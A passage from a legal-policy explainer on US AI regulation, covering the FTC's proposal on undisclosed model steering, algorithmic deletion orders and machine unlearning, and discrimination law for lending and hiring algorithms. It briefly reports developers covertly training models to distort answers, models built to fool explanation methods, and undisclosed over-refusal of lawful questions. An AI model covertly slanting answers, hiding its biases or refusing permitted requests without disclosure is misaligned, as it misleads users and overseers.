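The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers to correct what it sees as "historical injustices." Ordinary errors don't count. Spencer Fane (2026) adds that the FTC doesn't object to developers blocking illegal content or preventing cyberattacks. A developer can also avoid liability by telling users, clearly and persistently, that its system puts certain objectives ahead of their requests.

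In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which seeks a single national framework for AI in place of differing state rules. According to the FTC (2026), he directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models." The FTC singled out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination. It said the law appeared to coerce companies into changing outputs to serve the state's "ideological objectives." In the FTC's view, a state law that makes a company deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5 of the FTC Act, so federal law overrides it.

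Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the rules in question. The state has since revised its law, and the FTC's argument could apply to the new version or to similar laws elsewhere.

The argument about overriding state law is weak. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, points out that a company could adjust its model as a state requires and tell users it has done so. The FTC itself reasons that an adequate disclosure prevents deception, so the company could obey both laws. A policy statement is also only guidance, so a court would decide for itself whether the two laws conflict.

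Sayyed, a former FTC official, agrees that AI companies have no exemption from Section 5 and that their motives are irrelevant. His main objection to the proposal is that the FTC infers one promise for an entire industry from slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner." Under its own 1983 deception test, the agency often needs evidence, such as a survey, that reasonable consumers think an advertisement makes the claim in question. The 90% figure shows that people rely on AI, but not what they think its developers trained it to do. Sayyed suggests that the FTC could use its 6(b) power to find out.

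### The objections from free speech

Most of the other objections concern the First Amendment. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that social media platforms engage in protected expression when they choose which posts to display and how. The ACLU (2026) argues that developers make similar editorial choices when they decide what a model should write. It cites OpenAI's published instructions for its models to avoid gore and to answer factual questions from reliable sources.

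*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) compares the FTC's proposal to a rule for newspapers. Newspapers promise to report the truth and readers believe them, so by the FTC's logic a newspaper with an undisclosed ideology would have to change its editing or print a prominent disclaimer. The three groups also argue that developers have no neutral version of a model to return to, because a model fresh from its initial training is of little practical use and developers must make judgments about good answers to turn it into a product.

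The FTC once took a similar view. In 2004 it declined to challenge Fox News over the slogan "Fair and Balanced." Its chairman said that judging the news content was up to the American people, as Keith Fentonmiller recalls in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026). Fentonmiller also discusses Truthly, a Catholic chatbot that discloses its worldview but promises users the truth. He thinks the FTC could find the disclosure inadequate because it conflicts with that promise.

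These objections have limits. The Supreme Court has not decided whether training a model is protected expression, and the First Amendment doesn't protect fraud. If a company advertised that its model had no political slant but secretly trained it to have one, the FTC could bring a fairly ordinary deception case. The ACLU also accepts that states and federal agencies can regulate AI that makes hiring or housing decisions, because discrimination in those decisions is conduct, not speech. That distinction helps state laws like Colorado's more than it helps the FTC.

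The critics' best point is that the proposal is one-sided. The FTC's examples of improper steering include "equity" and left-wing ideology, but the proposal exempts some safety refusals whether or not users expect them. As Sayyed notes, an undisclosed refusal also steers users away from what they asked for. The exemption covers content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect, as well as limits for cybersecurity. A cautious developer may train its model to refuse much more, including some lawful questions about dangerous subjects. It's unclear whether the FTC would require the developer to disclose those refusals.

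The comment period for the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31, 2026, and the Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August.

### Are the two positions consistent?

A model's maker can, in principle, be liable for what the model writes. The Rytr reversal concerns what users do with a model, while the 2026 proposal concerns what a developer leads users to believe about it. A company can be responsible for its own claims without being responsible for its customers' lies. Ferguson made this distinction in 2024, when he dissented in Rytr but supported the DoNotPay case on the same day.

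Even after the Rytr reversal, a developer can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer is using its model for fraud. This may matter more to large AI companies than it did to Rytr, since a company that monitors accounts for abuse will sometimes find it. The rule could discourage monitoring, although the "reason to know" standard should limit how much developers gain by monitoring less.

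The FTC's reasoning in the two matters is harder to reconcile. In Rytr, Ferguson wanted facts linking the product to actual deception, and he criticized the agency for assuming how people would use it. In the 2026 proposal, the FTC assumes what consumers expect from every AI company. According to Sayyed, its main evidence that developers secretly distort facts is one news story about an employee's remarks. Some of this difference is justified, because a deception case requires only that a claim is likely to mislead, and a policy statement is not an accusation against any company. But the FTC would still need to show that a company made the claim.

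Ferguson also warned in 2024 that the Rytr case threatened free speech because it penalized a product that helps people write. He said Congress had not given the FTC power to regulate AI and that the agency "should not bend the law to get at AI." The 2026 proposal affects speech more directly, because the FTC would have to examine a model's answers to decide whether its developer had distorted them. Both decisions followed White House instructions, which probably explains the change better than any legal principle.

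The FTC could make its positions consistent by narrowing the proposal. Sayyed would limit it to checkable claims, such as whether a model consulted the sources its maker said it would, and exclude opinions, advice and creative writing. Developers would then be liable for specific false claims about their models, whatever the politics behind them, and for misuse they knew or should have known about.

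## Can a regulator order a model deleted?

The FTC's settlement with Rite Aid required the company to delete algorithms as well as photos. Lawyers call this algorithmic disgorgement, an order to delete models or algorithms built from data that a company obtained or used unlawfully. The name comes from ordinary disgorgement, in which a court makes a wrongdoer give up its profits. Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts at least ten such FTC orders since 2019. All but one were settlements, and in the remaining case the company never responded.

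Earlier FTC orders made companies delete data but let them keep the algorithms they had built with it, according to the law firm Weil (2021). Companies therefore kept much of the data's benefit, because a trained model can run without its training data.

### The first two orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, wanted personality profiles of American voters. In 2014 it worked with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher whose Facebook app paid people a few dollars to answer survey questions and share their profile data. Kogan used their answers and the pages they had "liked" to train an algorithm that predicted personality from likes alone. He could then score the users' Facebook friends, who had never taken the survey. The app collected data on at least 250,000 users and 50 million friends, according to Commissioner Noah Phillips in *Opinion of the Commission* (2019). Half the participants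 at first refused to share their profiles. The app then promised not to download their names or "any other identifiable information," but it collected their Facebook IDs.

The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 gave Cambridge Analytica ten days from the order's effective date to delete the data and any work product, including algorithms and equations, that came from it "in whole or in part." The company was already bankrupt and had not answered the complaint. Kogan and Alexander Nix, the company's former chief executive, agreed to similar terms in settlements.

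Everalbum ran Ever, a photo storage app, and in 2017 added a feature that grouped pictures by the faces in them. The FTC alleged that Everalbum used customers' photos to develop its own facial recognition technology. Everalbum implied on its website that it would not apply face recognition unless a user turned it on, but the feature was on by default, and most users could not turn it off until April 2019. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but allegedly did not.

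The company agreed to settle, and the order became final in May 2021. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* gave the company 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had deactivated their accounts. It had 90 days to delete face embeddings (numerical descriptions of faces) from users who had not consented to them, along with all "Affected Work Product."

The FTC's order against Everalbum defined "Affected Work Product" as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using" biometric information from Ever's users. The term has appeared in several later orders. Everalbum's definition sets no minimum, so one customer's photo in a dataset of millions would be enough to require deleting a model. It also has no exception for consent, so Everalbum could keep the face embedding of a user who agreed to it, but not a model trained on that user's photos.

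*FTC Breaks New Ground on Retention of Intellectual Property and Data* (Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021) described this settlement as apparently the first to require the deletion of intellectual property developed from unlawfully obtained data. Kogan and Nix had accepted a similar requirement two years earlier, but neither ran a technology business that depended on the algorithm.

Everalbum, now called Paravision, said it had already deleted the data and algorithms, according to Biometric Update's *FTC to publish compliance report on biometric privacy settlement with Paravision*. The World Privacy Forum persuaded the FTC to publish the company's compliance report, according to the group's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case*, so the public can check this claim a little further than usual. Outsiders would otherwise have had to request the report under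 freedom of information law.

In that 2022 report, Paravision confirmed that it had submitted its deletion statements on time. It added that the technology it sold was trained on public datasets, photos of consenting employees, and images from foreign suppliers under contract to obtain consent, and not on anything collected through Ever. Its response to the deletion requirements is one sentence long and describes no technical checks. Paravision also reported that its software ranked among the best in the world in face recognition tests, so losing the Ever models evidently did not ruin the company.

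### How later orders changed the terms

| Company | Main allegation | What it had to delete, besides data |
|---|---|---|
| WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and Kurbo (2022) | Collected children's data through a weight-loss app without parental consent | Models built in whole or in part with children's data from the program |
| Edmodo (2023) | Collected schoolchildren's data without valid consent from parents or schools | Models built with data collected without that consent |
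| Ring (2023) | Gave staff and contractors wide access to customers' home videos | Models it could reasonably identify as built from certain old recordings |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Used facial recognition carelessly | Models derived from images collected for the system |
| X-Mode/Outlogic and InMarket (2024) | Mishandled people's location data | Products made from the data, with exceptions such as consumer consent |
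| Gravy Analytics and Venntel (announced 2024, final 2025) | Sold data on visits to places such as clinics and churches | Data products made from past location data |

The FTC used a narrower definition in the Edmodo case than in Everalbum. The Department of Justice's *Joint Motion for Entry of Proposed Stipulated Order* (2023) covered only models built with children's data collected without consent from a parent or school. Edmodo could therefore keep a model trained entirely on properly collected data, which seems fairer.

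Ring, a home camera company owned by Amazon, got even better terms. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) required it to delete only models that came from reviewing and annotating recordings collected before March 2018, and only those it had identified or reasonably could identify. Ring could keep a model if deletion was "technically infeasible," provided its chief executive swore to that and explained why. Deleting a file is rarely infeasible, so the exception was presumably meant for models built into other products.

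Along with their deletion orders, WW and Kurbo paid a $1.5 million penalty, according to the FTC, and Ring paid $5.8 million for customer refunds. The Department of Justice suspended Edmodo's $6 million penalty because the company could not pay it, but a deletion order can still affect a company that has no money for a fine.

The Rite Aid order was new in two ways. First, Lee points out that the FTC had not accused Rite Aid of collecting the images illegally, only of using the system unfairly. Second, the order required Rite Aid to tell other companies that had received the images to delete them and any algorithms developed from them. Those companies had not signed the settlement, and it's unclear what would happen if they refused. The order may not have covered the software that produced the false matches, because it applied to models derived from Rite Aid's images, and a vendor could have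 trained its model on other data.

The data-broker orders used the word "products," which can include things other than models, such as a list of people who visited a clinic. Gravy Analytics and Venntel sold such lists, according to the FTC (2025). The FTC said X-Mode could keep its data and products if consumers consented or if it made the data anonymous or non-sensitive. According to Hunton, a law firm, the terms of the final orders in January 2025 included deleting past location data and the products developed from it.

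### Where the power comes from

The FTC Act does not mention deleting models, whereas the Copyright Act expressly lets courts order the destruction of infringing copies. Section 5 lets the FTC order a company to "cease and desist" from an unfair or deceptive practice. Courts have long allowed these orders to go beyond the exact violation, so that the company can't resume the practice in a slightly different form. The Supreme Court endorsed this approach, which lawyers call "fencing in," in a 1965 case about a Colgate-Palmolive commercial that pretended to show shaving cream softening sandpaper.

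Phillips cited that decision in the Cambridge Analytica opinion. But he described the deletion clause in a single sentence, without explaining why the algorithms had to be deleted along with the data. He had little need to explain this because nobody had opposed the clause.

Fencing in doesn't fit deletion perfectly, because its purpose is to prevent future violations and a finished model is the product of a past one. The FTC's best answer is probably that a company that keeps using the model is still benefiting from the deception, and would have reason to deceive people again if it were allowed to keep the model. A judge might accept this argument for a face recognition model built from misused photos, but it would be harder to accept if the unlawful data made up a tiny part of the training set.

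The Supreme Court took away the FTC's main route to refunds in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, decided in April 2021, between the announcement of the Everalbum settlement and the final order. Section 13(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency ask a federal court for a "permanent injunction." Lower courts had read this to include the power to order repayment, and one had ordered the payday lender Scott Tucker and his companies to pay $1.27 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously held that an injunction under this section does not include money. It reasoned that the section is meant to stop present and future conduct, and that Congress had provided other routes to refunds, with more safeguards for defendants. An appeals court reversed the award against Tucker that June, according to LexBlog.

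The decision did not settle whether the FTC can order deletion. The agency can argue that deletion isn't a payment and that *AMG* left its power to seek injunctions intact. A company could reply that the FTC itself calls the remedy disgorgement, which the Court said Section 13(b) does not allow. The company could also argue that if the section is meant to govern future conduct, the agency can't use it to confiscate the results of past conduct.

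That reply would work better against the Ring order than the Everalbum order. The FTC sued Ring in court under Section 13(b), but it issued the Everalbum order itself, using its separate power to make companies cease and desist. *AMG* did not concern that power.

Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, expected the FTC to keep seeking deletion until a court told it to stop. They noted that the agency can often get settlement terms that a court might not grant. A long list of settlements is therefore fairly weak evidence that the FTC could win the same terms at trial.

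### Taking data out of a model

The surest way to comply is to destroy the model and every copy of it. A company that still needs a model can then train a new one from scratch without the forbidden data. Retraining is simple in principle but can be very expensive.

Machine unlearning is meant to avoid this expense by removing the influence of chosen data without fully retraining the model. The strict version must produce a model that could equally well have come from training without the data. Approximate methods adjust the existing model until it behaves roughly as if it had never been trained on the data.

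One strict method must be set up before training. Suppose a company splits its training data at random into 20 equal parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each, so that each record influences only one model. The company makes predictions by combining the 20 models' answers, for instance by majority vote. To delete a customer's record, the company removes it and retrains only the model that used it, which takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to start over.

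The amount of retraining that sharding avoids shrinks quickly as the number of records to delete grows. If 100 records are spread randomly across 20 shards, the chance that a given shard contains none of them is (19/20)^100, or about 0.6%. On average, only about 0.12 of the 20 shards would contain none, so the company will usually have to retrain everything. With ten records, about 12 shards would not need retraining. The total size of the dataset hardly matters, so deleting 100 records from a billion requires retraining about as many shards as deleting 100 from a million.

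A company could do better by putting its legally risky data together in one shard. But it has to guess in advance which data will cause trouble, and grouping the data wouldn't have helped Everalbum if Ever photos made up most of its training data.

Large language models are harder still, because their abilities come from training one very large network on an enormous amount of text. Twenty networks each trained on a twentieth of the text would probably be much weaker, and the developer would have to run all of them to answer each question. The same information also tends to appear in many places, so if a developer removes a person's blog post, the model may still learn its contents from quotations, copies and summaries elsewhere.

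Approximate unlearning is cheaper, but it may hide information rather than remove it. Researchers have repeatedly recovered supposedly forgotten material by training a model a little more. A dataset's influence can also spread well beyond the model first trained on it, because developers adapt one model into many products and use its outputs to train others.

Unlearning probably wouldn't satisfy an order like Everalbum's, because the definition of Affected Work Product depends on how a company developed a model, and unlearning doesn't change that history. The legal case for sharding is stronger, because most of the 20 models would never have used the record. An agency that wanted to permit unlearning could say so in the order and specify a test.

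### How would anyone know?

The FTC relies mostly on sworn statements to verify deletion. Everalbum had to confirm each deletion under penalty of perjury, keep records of its compliance, and produce them within ten days if asked. The agency could also interview the company's staff. These powers are useful if someone suspects a lie, but a model fits on an ordinary storage drive, so a copy is easy to hide.

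The Cambridge Analytica case shows why a company's word that it has deleted data may not be enough. After press reports in 2015, Facebook demanded that the firms involved delete its users' data. Kogan and SCL Elections, an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica, certified that they had done so. Phillips found that other people or companies still had the data.

Checking a retrained model is easier if the developer has kept good records. An inspector could compare the list of training files with the forbidden data, then rerun part of the training to see whether it produces the recorded result. That requires access to the developer's systems and a lot of technical skill, and the inspector still has to trust that the list is complete.

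An inspector could also test the model directly, usually with a method called membership inference. The test compares how well the model predicts the records whose influence should have been removed with how well it predicts similar records it was never trained on. If it predicts the first group much better, some influence probably remains. Similar results for both groups don't prove that the influence is gone, because a large model may have been trained on a document only once among billions, which leaves an effect too small for the test to detect. And since different datasets can in principle produce the same model, the model alone can't prove what its developer trained it on.

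### Deletion orders abroad

In January 2025 South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission ordered the Chinese payment company Alipay to destroy a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money for a purchase. The Korean payment app Kakao Pay had sent Alipay data on about 40 million users without their consent, so that Alipay could calculate scores for Apple's app store. The commission also fined Kakao Pay and Apple. As in the FTC's early orders, the unlawful data was central to the model, and the model had one narrow purpose.

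Other foreign orders have mostly targeted data. In 2021, Australia's privacy commissioner ordered Clearview AI, which built a face search engine from online photos, to destroy its images and face templates of Australians. In 2022, Britain's data protection regulator ordered it to delete British residents' data. Deleting face templates, which the software produces, leaves the underlying face recognition model in place. European data protection authorities have jointly said that they could order the erasure of an unlawfully trained model.

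### Does deletion fit the wrong?

The case for deletion is that nobody should profit from breaking the law. Weil notes that Rebecca Slaughter, then the FTC's acting chair, compared deletion to the agency's long practice of making companies give up money they had earned by deceiving customers. Rohit Chopra, a fellow commissioner, said Everalbum had to "forfeit the fruits of its deception." If a company could keep the model, it would have little reason to ask for consent first. The threat of deletion matters more where the FTC can't fine a first offender.

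Deterrence is the strongest argument for deletion orders. Gesser and colleagues point out that a complex model can take years and millions of dollars to build, and that a company may use one dataset for several models. They advise companies to record which data goes into which model. That is good practice even if the FTC never investigates, but companies might not do it without the threat of deletion.

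Lee thinks deletion is often the wrong remedy. She argues that AI systems depend on chains of companies supplying one another with data, models and software, so deletion can hurt innocent customers while the company at fault loses little. A clinic might have to stop using a model because of something a company further up the chain did. A deployer like Rite Aid, which got its system from vendors, may have no model of its own to delete.

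Lee also objects to the assumption that the company would have had no model if it had obeyed the law. It might have built a similar one lawfully, as Paravision apparently did later. Ordinary disgorgement tries to take the profit that came from the wrongdoing. If 1% of a model's training data was unlawful and the model would have been nearly as good without it, an order to delete the whole model takes far more than that. But it is hard to work out how much one portion of the data contributed, and regulators may reasonably not want the company that broke the law to benefit from that uncertainty.

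Deletion also doesn't remedy some kinds of harm. If a stranger has watched someone's private video, deleting a model doesn't undo that loss of privacy. And if a model is dangerous because of what it can do, the developer may be able to build an equally dangerous one from lawful data.

Deletion seems right when a model was built mainly from unlawful data, as Kogan's algorithm was, and few outsiders depend on it. In other cases, an agency could give the company a deadline to replace the model with one trained without that data. Customers would then have time to switch, though the company would still have to pay for another training run.

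### Would anyone do it to a frontier model?

The FTC has become less keen on ordering deletion. Mark Meador, one of the two commissioners who set aside the Rytr order, told a conference in March 2026 that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures." Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that he kept "all options" open but said a remedy has to solve the problem. On the day he spoke, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over their handling of data. Neither that settlement nor the FTC's $10 million children's privacy settlement with Disney required deletion.

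Party alone doesn't explain the difference, since the FTC issued the Cambridge Analytica order and first accepted the Everalbum settlement under a Republican chairman, Joseph Simons. But the agency's current leadership says it does not want to use settlements to regulate privacy in advance, and the White House has told it to avoid burdening AI innovation.

Read literally, the Everalbum definition would cover a frontier model if its developer had trained it on even one unlawfully collected photo. An agency seems very unlikely to insist on deleting such a model, because thousands of businesses may depend on it and the developer could afford to take the FTC to court, where the agency might lose the power to order deletion at all. Ring's settlement suggests that a large company could at least negotiate much narrower terms. The Korean commission was willing to act against a company as big as Alipay,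 but destroying a scoring model is far less disruptive than destroying a general-purpose one.

The agency would more likely order the developer to delete the unlawful data and train its next model without it. Developers replace their frontier models often, so this would cost much less than deleting the current model immediately and might bring most of the same benefit within a year or so. The agency would also have to bar the developer from training the new model on the old one's answers, which could carry over some of the data's influence.

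An advantage of deletion over many older powers is that it can reach a model that a company has never released. The definition of Affected Work Product depends on what went into a model, not who uses it, so internal deployment would be no defense. But the agency would first need a violation to act on, and it would have to learn that the model exists, which outsiders may not know. If the developer has already published the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, the order won't remove copies that others have downloaded.

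## Do discrimination laws cover algorithms that pick borrowers and workers?

A lender or employer can break discrimination law with a model trained entirely on lawful data, because discrimination law, unlike a deletion order, depends on how a company treats people rather than how it built its model. The main US laws are the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers lending, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment. A lender or employer that programs its software to reject women clearly violates the law that applies to it.

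These laws are harder to apply when nobody meant to discriminate. A model trained on past loans or hires may favor traits that correlate with race or sex, such as a zip code or an unbroken work history, without anyone at the company knowing. US agencies had two main tools for such cases. One was the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice can be illegal because of its unequal effects. The other was a lender's duty to give reasons when it refuses credit. Since 2025 the federal government has largely stopped using disparate impact. It has also withdrawn its advice on how the duty to give reasons applies to AI, though the duty itself is still law.

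### How a disparate impact case works

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing scores on two general tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded Black applicants much more often than white ones, and the company could not show that they were related to the work. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII regardless of the company's motives. In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII, along with rules on what each side must prove.

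Suppose an employer uses software to score résumés and interviews only the people who score above a cutoff. A case against it would have three steps:

1. **Unequal effect.** The rejected applicants have to show that the software screens out one group substantially more than another.
2. **Business justification.** The employer then has to show that the screen is related to the job and necessary for the business. If it trained the model to imitate its managers' past choices, it may be able to show only that the model agrees with the managers, not that the people it picks do better work.
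3. **Less discriminatory alternative.** Even if the employer succeeds, the applicants can win by identifying another method that would serve its needs with less unequal effects, and that it refuses to adopt.

The third step could be especially powerful against algorithms because a developer can train and compare many versions of a model, which nobody could do with a human interviewer. Several versions may predict about equally well while rejecting different people. Suppose 60% of men and 40% of women pass the first version. If removing a variable for gaps in employment raises the women's pass rate to 50%, with no change for men and no loss of accuracy, an employer that knew this would struggle to defend the first version.

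Lending cases followed a similar pattern under Regulation B, the federal regulation that carries out ECOA. Its official commentary used the example of a minimum income for a line of credit, which might exclude more women than men. A lender could probably keep the requirement if income predicted repayment.

### What the four-fifths rule proves

In 1978, the EEOC and other federal agencies adopted a rough test for the first step. They divide each group's pass rate by the highest group's pass rate, and generally treat a ratio below four fifths (0.8) as evidence of an unequal effect. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass a screen, the ratio is 0.40/0.60, or about 0.67, which is below the threshold.

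That result doesn't prove illegal discrimination, because the employer can still justify the screen. It may not even show that the software treats the groups differently, because the ratio doesn't account for chance. If every applicant had a 50% chance of passing, a gap at least this large would appear less than 1% of the time with 100 men and 100 women. With ten of each, six men and four women passing would give the same ratio, but a gap at least that large would appear about half the time.

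A ratio above 0.8 doesn't clear the employer either. If 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women pass, the ratio is 0.9, but the gap is extremely unlikely to be due to luck. If 99% of men and 95% of women pass, the ratio is 0.96, even though the software rejects women five times as often as men.

Courts often consider statistical significance as well as the four-fifths rule. A software vendor's assurance that its product satisfies the rule therefore gives an employer less protection than it seems to, particularly if the vendor tested the product on another employer's applicants.

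### The duty to give reasons

Under ECOA, a lender that refuses credit has to give the applicant its specific reasons in an adverse action notice. The duty also applies when a lender closes an account or worsens the terms for one customer in particular. This requirement makes it harder for a lender to hide discrimination, because the lender has to commit to an explanation. An applicant who knows the reason can also correct an error or try to improve their credit.

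Congress began requiring lenders to explain credit denials in the 1970s, when a loan officer could usually say why an application had failed. A machine learning model may combine hundreds of variables in ways that nobody at the bank can describe. The CFPB's *Circular 2022-03* (2022) stated that a lender could not excuse a missing or inaccurate explanation by saying that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand." The circular implied that lenders should not use a model whose decisions they can't explain accurately, though it didn't ban any kind of model.

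The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with how specific a lender's reasons must be. Regulation B includes a sample form with a checklist of common reasons, but the bureau said that a lender breaks the law if it ticks the closest reason and that is not the real one. If an algorithm rejects someone because of their profession, for instance, "insufficient projected income" is probably not an adequate reason, even if the lender treats profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop or what the customer bought, rather than just "purchasing history."

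The CFPB acknowledged that a lender has to name the factor but doesn't have to explain why it matters. A customer might therefore learn that shopping at a certain kind of store lowered their credit limit, but not how that relates to repaying a debt.

### How lenders get reasons out of a model

With a traditional scorecard, an applicant earns points for each factor, and the lender reports the factors on which they fell furthest short. But it has to decide what to compare them with. Regulation B's commentary allows a comparison with applicants who scored at or just above the cutoff, or with all applicants. In this invented example, the choice changes the answer:

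| Factor | Applicant's points | Average at or just above the cutoff | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of accounts | 40 | 60 | 52 |
| Card balances | 50 | 65 | 68 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points for the age of their accounts under the first method, and 18 points for their card balances under the second. A notice giving either reason would be acceptable, but the applicant can quickly do something about only the card balances.

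A complex model has no separate points for each factor, so lenders often estimate them afterwards. One popular method uses Shapley values, an idea from game theory. Suppose a model gives an applicant 700 with a clean record, 690 with late payments alone, 680 with high card balances alone, and 600 with both. The cutoff is 650, and the applicant has both problems. The method adds the problems in each possible order and averages the drop in score that each one causes:

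- If late payments come first, they cost 10 points and high balances then cost 90.
- If high balances come first, they cost 20 points and late payments then cost 80.
- On average, late payments cost 45 points and high balances cost 55.

The notice would therefore list high balances first and late payments second. This summarizes the model fairly, but it leaves out that fixing either problem would be enough, which is what the applicant would most like to know.

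Real models have too many factors for software to try every order, so it has to approximate. Its designers must also choose how to remove a factor. If the software swaps in other people's values one at a time, it may test unrealistic applicants, such as a surgeon with a cashier's income. When two factors overlap, as profession and income do, different methods can attribute different shares of the result to each. A lender could then name income when its model relied mostly on profession, the mistake the 2023 circular warned about.

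The CFPB recognized this problem in an endnote to its 2022 circular, where it said that such explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. That can be difficult when lenders use these methods because nobody understands the model. Researchers have also built deliberately biased models for which popular explanation methods pointed to harmless-looking factors. So these notices are useful to the people who get them but are weak evidence about whether a model discriminates. Finding that out requires comparing results across many applicants.

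The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. They were among 67 documents it withdrew that day, according to the National Consumer Law Center's advice to lawyers on how to keep using them in court (NCLC 2025). Lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from ECOA and Regulation B, and the circulars were only guidance. The regulation's commentary warns lenders against ticking the closest reason on the form. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists adverse action notices among the subjects that Regulation B covers. Lenders lost the worked examples for AI and a fairly clear signal that the bureau intended to enforce them.

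Job applicants have no general right to be told why they were rejected, but under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, an employer that rejects someone because of a report from an outside company has to tell them so. In 2024 the CFPB issued a circular applying that law to algorithmic scores that outside firms sell to employers, but withdrew it on the same day as the others. In January 2026 job applicants made a similar argument in a lawsuit against Eightfold, which makes hiring software. They argued that its scores were consumer reports, which would give applicants a right to see and dispute them.

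### The EEOC on hiring software

The EEOC issued guidance on hiring software in May 2022 and May 2023. In the first document, which covered the Americans with Disabilities Act, the agency warned that software can screen out people who could do the job with a reasonable accommodation. For example, a video interview program might give a low score to someone with a speech impairment. The agency advised employers to tell applicants how to request another kind of test.

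The EEOC's second document applied disparate impact under Title VII to algorithms. It said an employer could be liable for a tool bought from a vendor, even if the vendor had assured the employer that the tool was fair. It advised employers to ask vendors what testing they had done and to keep checking the results themselves. This put the burden on employers, who often can't inspect the model, and left open whether the developer was liable too.

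The agency's best-known settlement in this area involved very simple software. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The EEOC alleged that in 2020 the company programmed its application system to automatically reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, turning away more than 200 qualified applicants. One applicant discovered this when she submitted two applications that were identical except for the date of birth and got an interview only with the one that made her younger.

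iTutorGroup denied wrongdoing and agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 to the rejected applicants. Lawyers often call this the EEOC's first AI discrimination settlement, but the software was following an explicit instruction, so the agency needed only the ordinary ban on intentional age discrimination. The case says little about a model that learns to reject older people by itself. It does show how an applicant can expose a crude rule with two applications. A subtler bias would take many more, or access to the employer's records.

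### Is the software vendor liable?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used hiring software from Workday. He said all of them turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In February 2023 he sued Workday itself, in federal court in California, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

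Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer and that its customers made the decisions. The discrimination statutes cover employment agencies and an employer's "agents" as well as employers. In April 2024 the EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley, arguing that Workday could qualify as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent.

Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory in July 2024 and let Mobley's disparate impact claims proceed. She reasoned that employers had allegedly handed Workday part of the traditional hiring function of rejecting some candidates and recommending others. If the law didn't cover such a company, an employer could delegate its hiring and leave applicants with nobody to sue over how the vendor did it. She distinguished Workday's tools from ordinary office software, such as a spreadsheet that sorts candidates by criteria the employer has chosen.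 She rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed Mobley to pursue his age claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's software had scored, sorted, ranked or screened since September 2020. Workday had reported 1.1 billion rejected applications in that period. It argued that the group could include hundreds of millions of people, but Lin did not accept the group's size as a reason not to notify them of the case. In July she included in the group applicants whom employers had assessed with HiredScore, an AI product Workday had acquired.

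None of these rulings decided whether Workday's software discriminates. At the first stage Lin had to assume that Mobley's allegations were true, and evidence at a later stage could show that employers controlled more of the process than he alleged. Other courts may disagree with her about agents. Two federal appeals courts, covering six states in the Midwest and Southeast, have also held that outside job applicants can't bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law.

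Even if other courts follow Lin, her reasoning probably would not cover most frontier developers unless they sell hiring tools themselves. Workday sells a product for screening applicants, whereas the developer of a general-purpose model may not know that an employer is pasting résumés into it, and no employer has asked that developer to take over its hiring. When another company builds a screening tool on top of the model, that company looks more like the agent.

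### The federal government abandons disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." He argued in the order that the doctrine pushes businesses to consider race in order to balance their numbers by race, and that doing so is itself a form of discrimination. He told agencies to give enforcement of such liability low priority and to review their pending cases.

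The EEOC had already removed its AI guidance from its website in January 2025. In September it told its staff to close, by the end of the month, pending charges that rested only on disparate impact. Workers whose charges it closed could still sue, because Congress had written disparate impact into Title VII and a president can't repeal a statute.

But they lost the agency's help, which may matter more in cases about software than in most others. An applicant sees only their own rejection, but calculating even a four-fifths ratio requires the results for everyone who applied, which the employer or vendor holds. The EEOC can demand those records while it investigates. A private plaintiff generally has to file a lawsuit and get past a motion to dismiss first, as Mobley did.

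The CFPB went further and changed a regulation. It had already stopped using disparate impact when it examined and sued lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). In November 2025 it proposed removing the "effects test," Regulation B's name for the doctrine. It received about 64,500 comments in a 30-day period that ran over Thanksgiving, and most opposed the change. The bureau adopted the rule as proposed on April 22, 2026, and it took effect on July 21.

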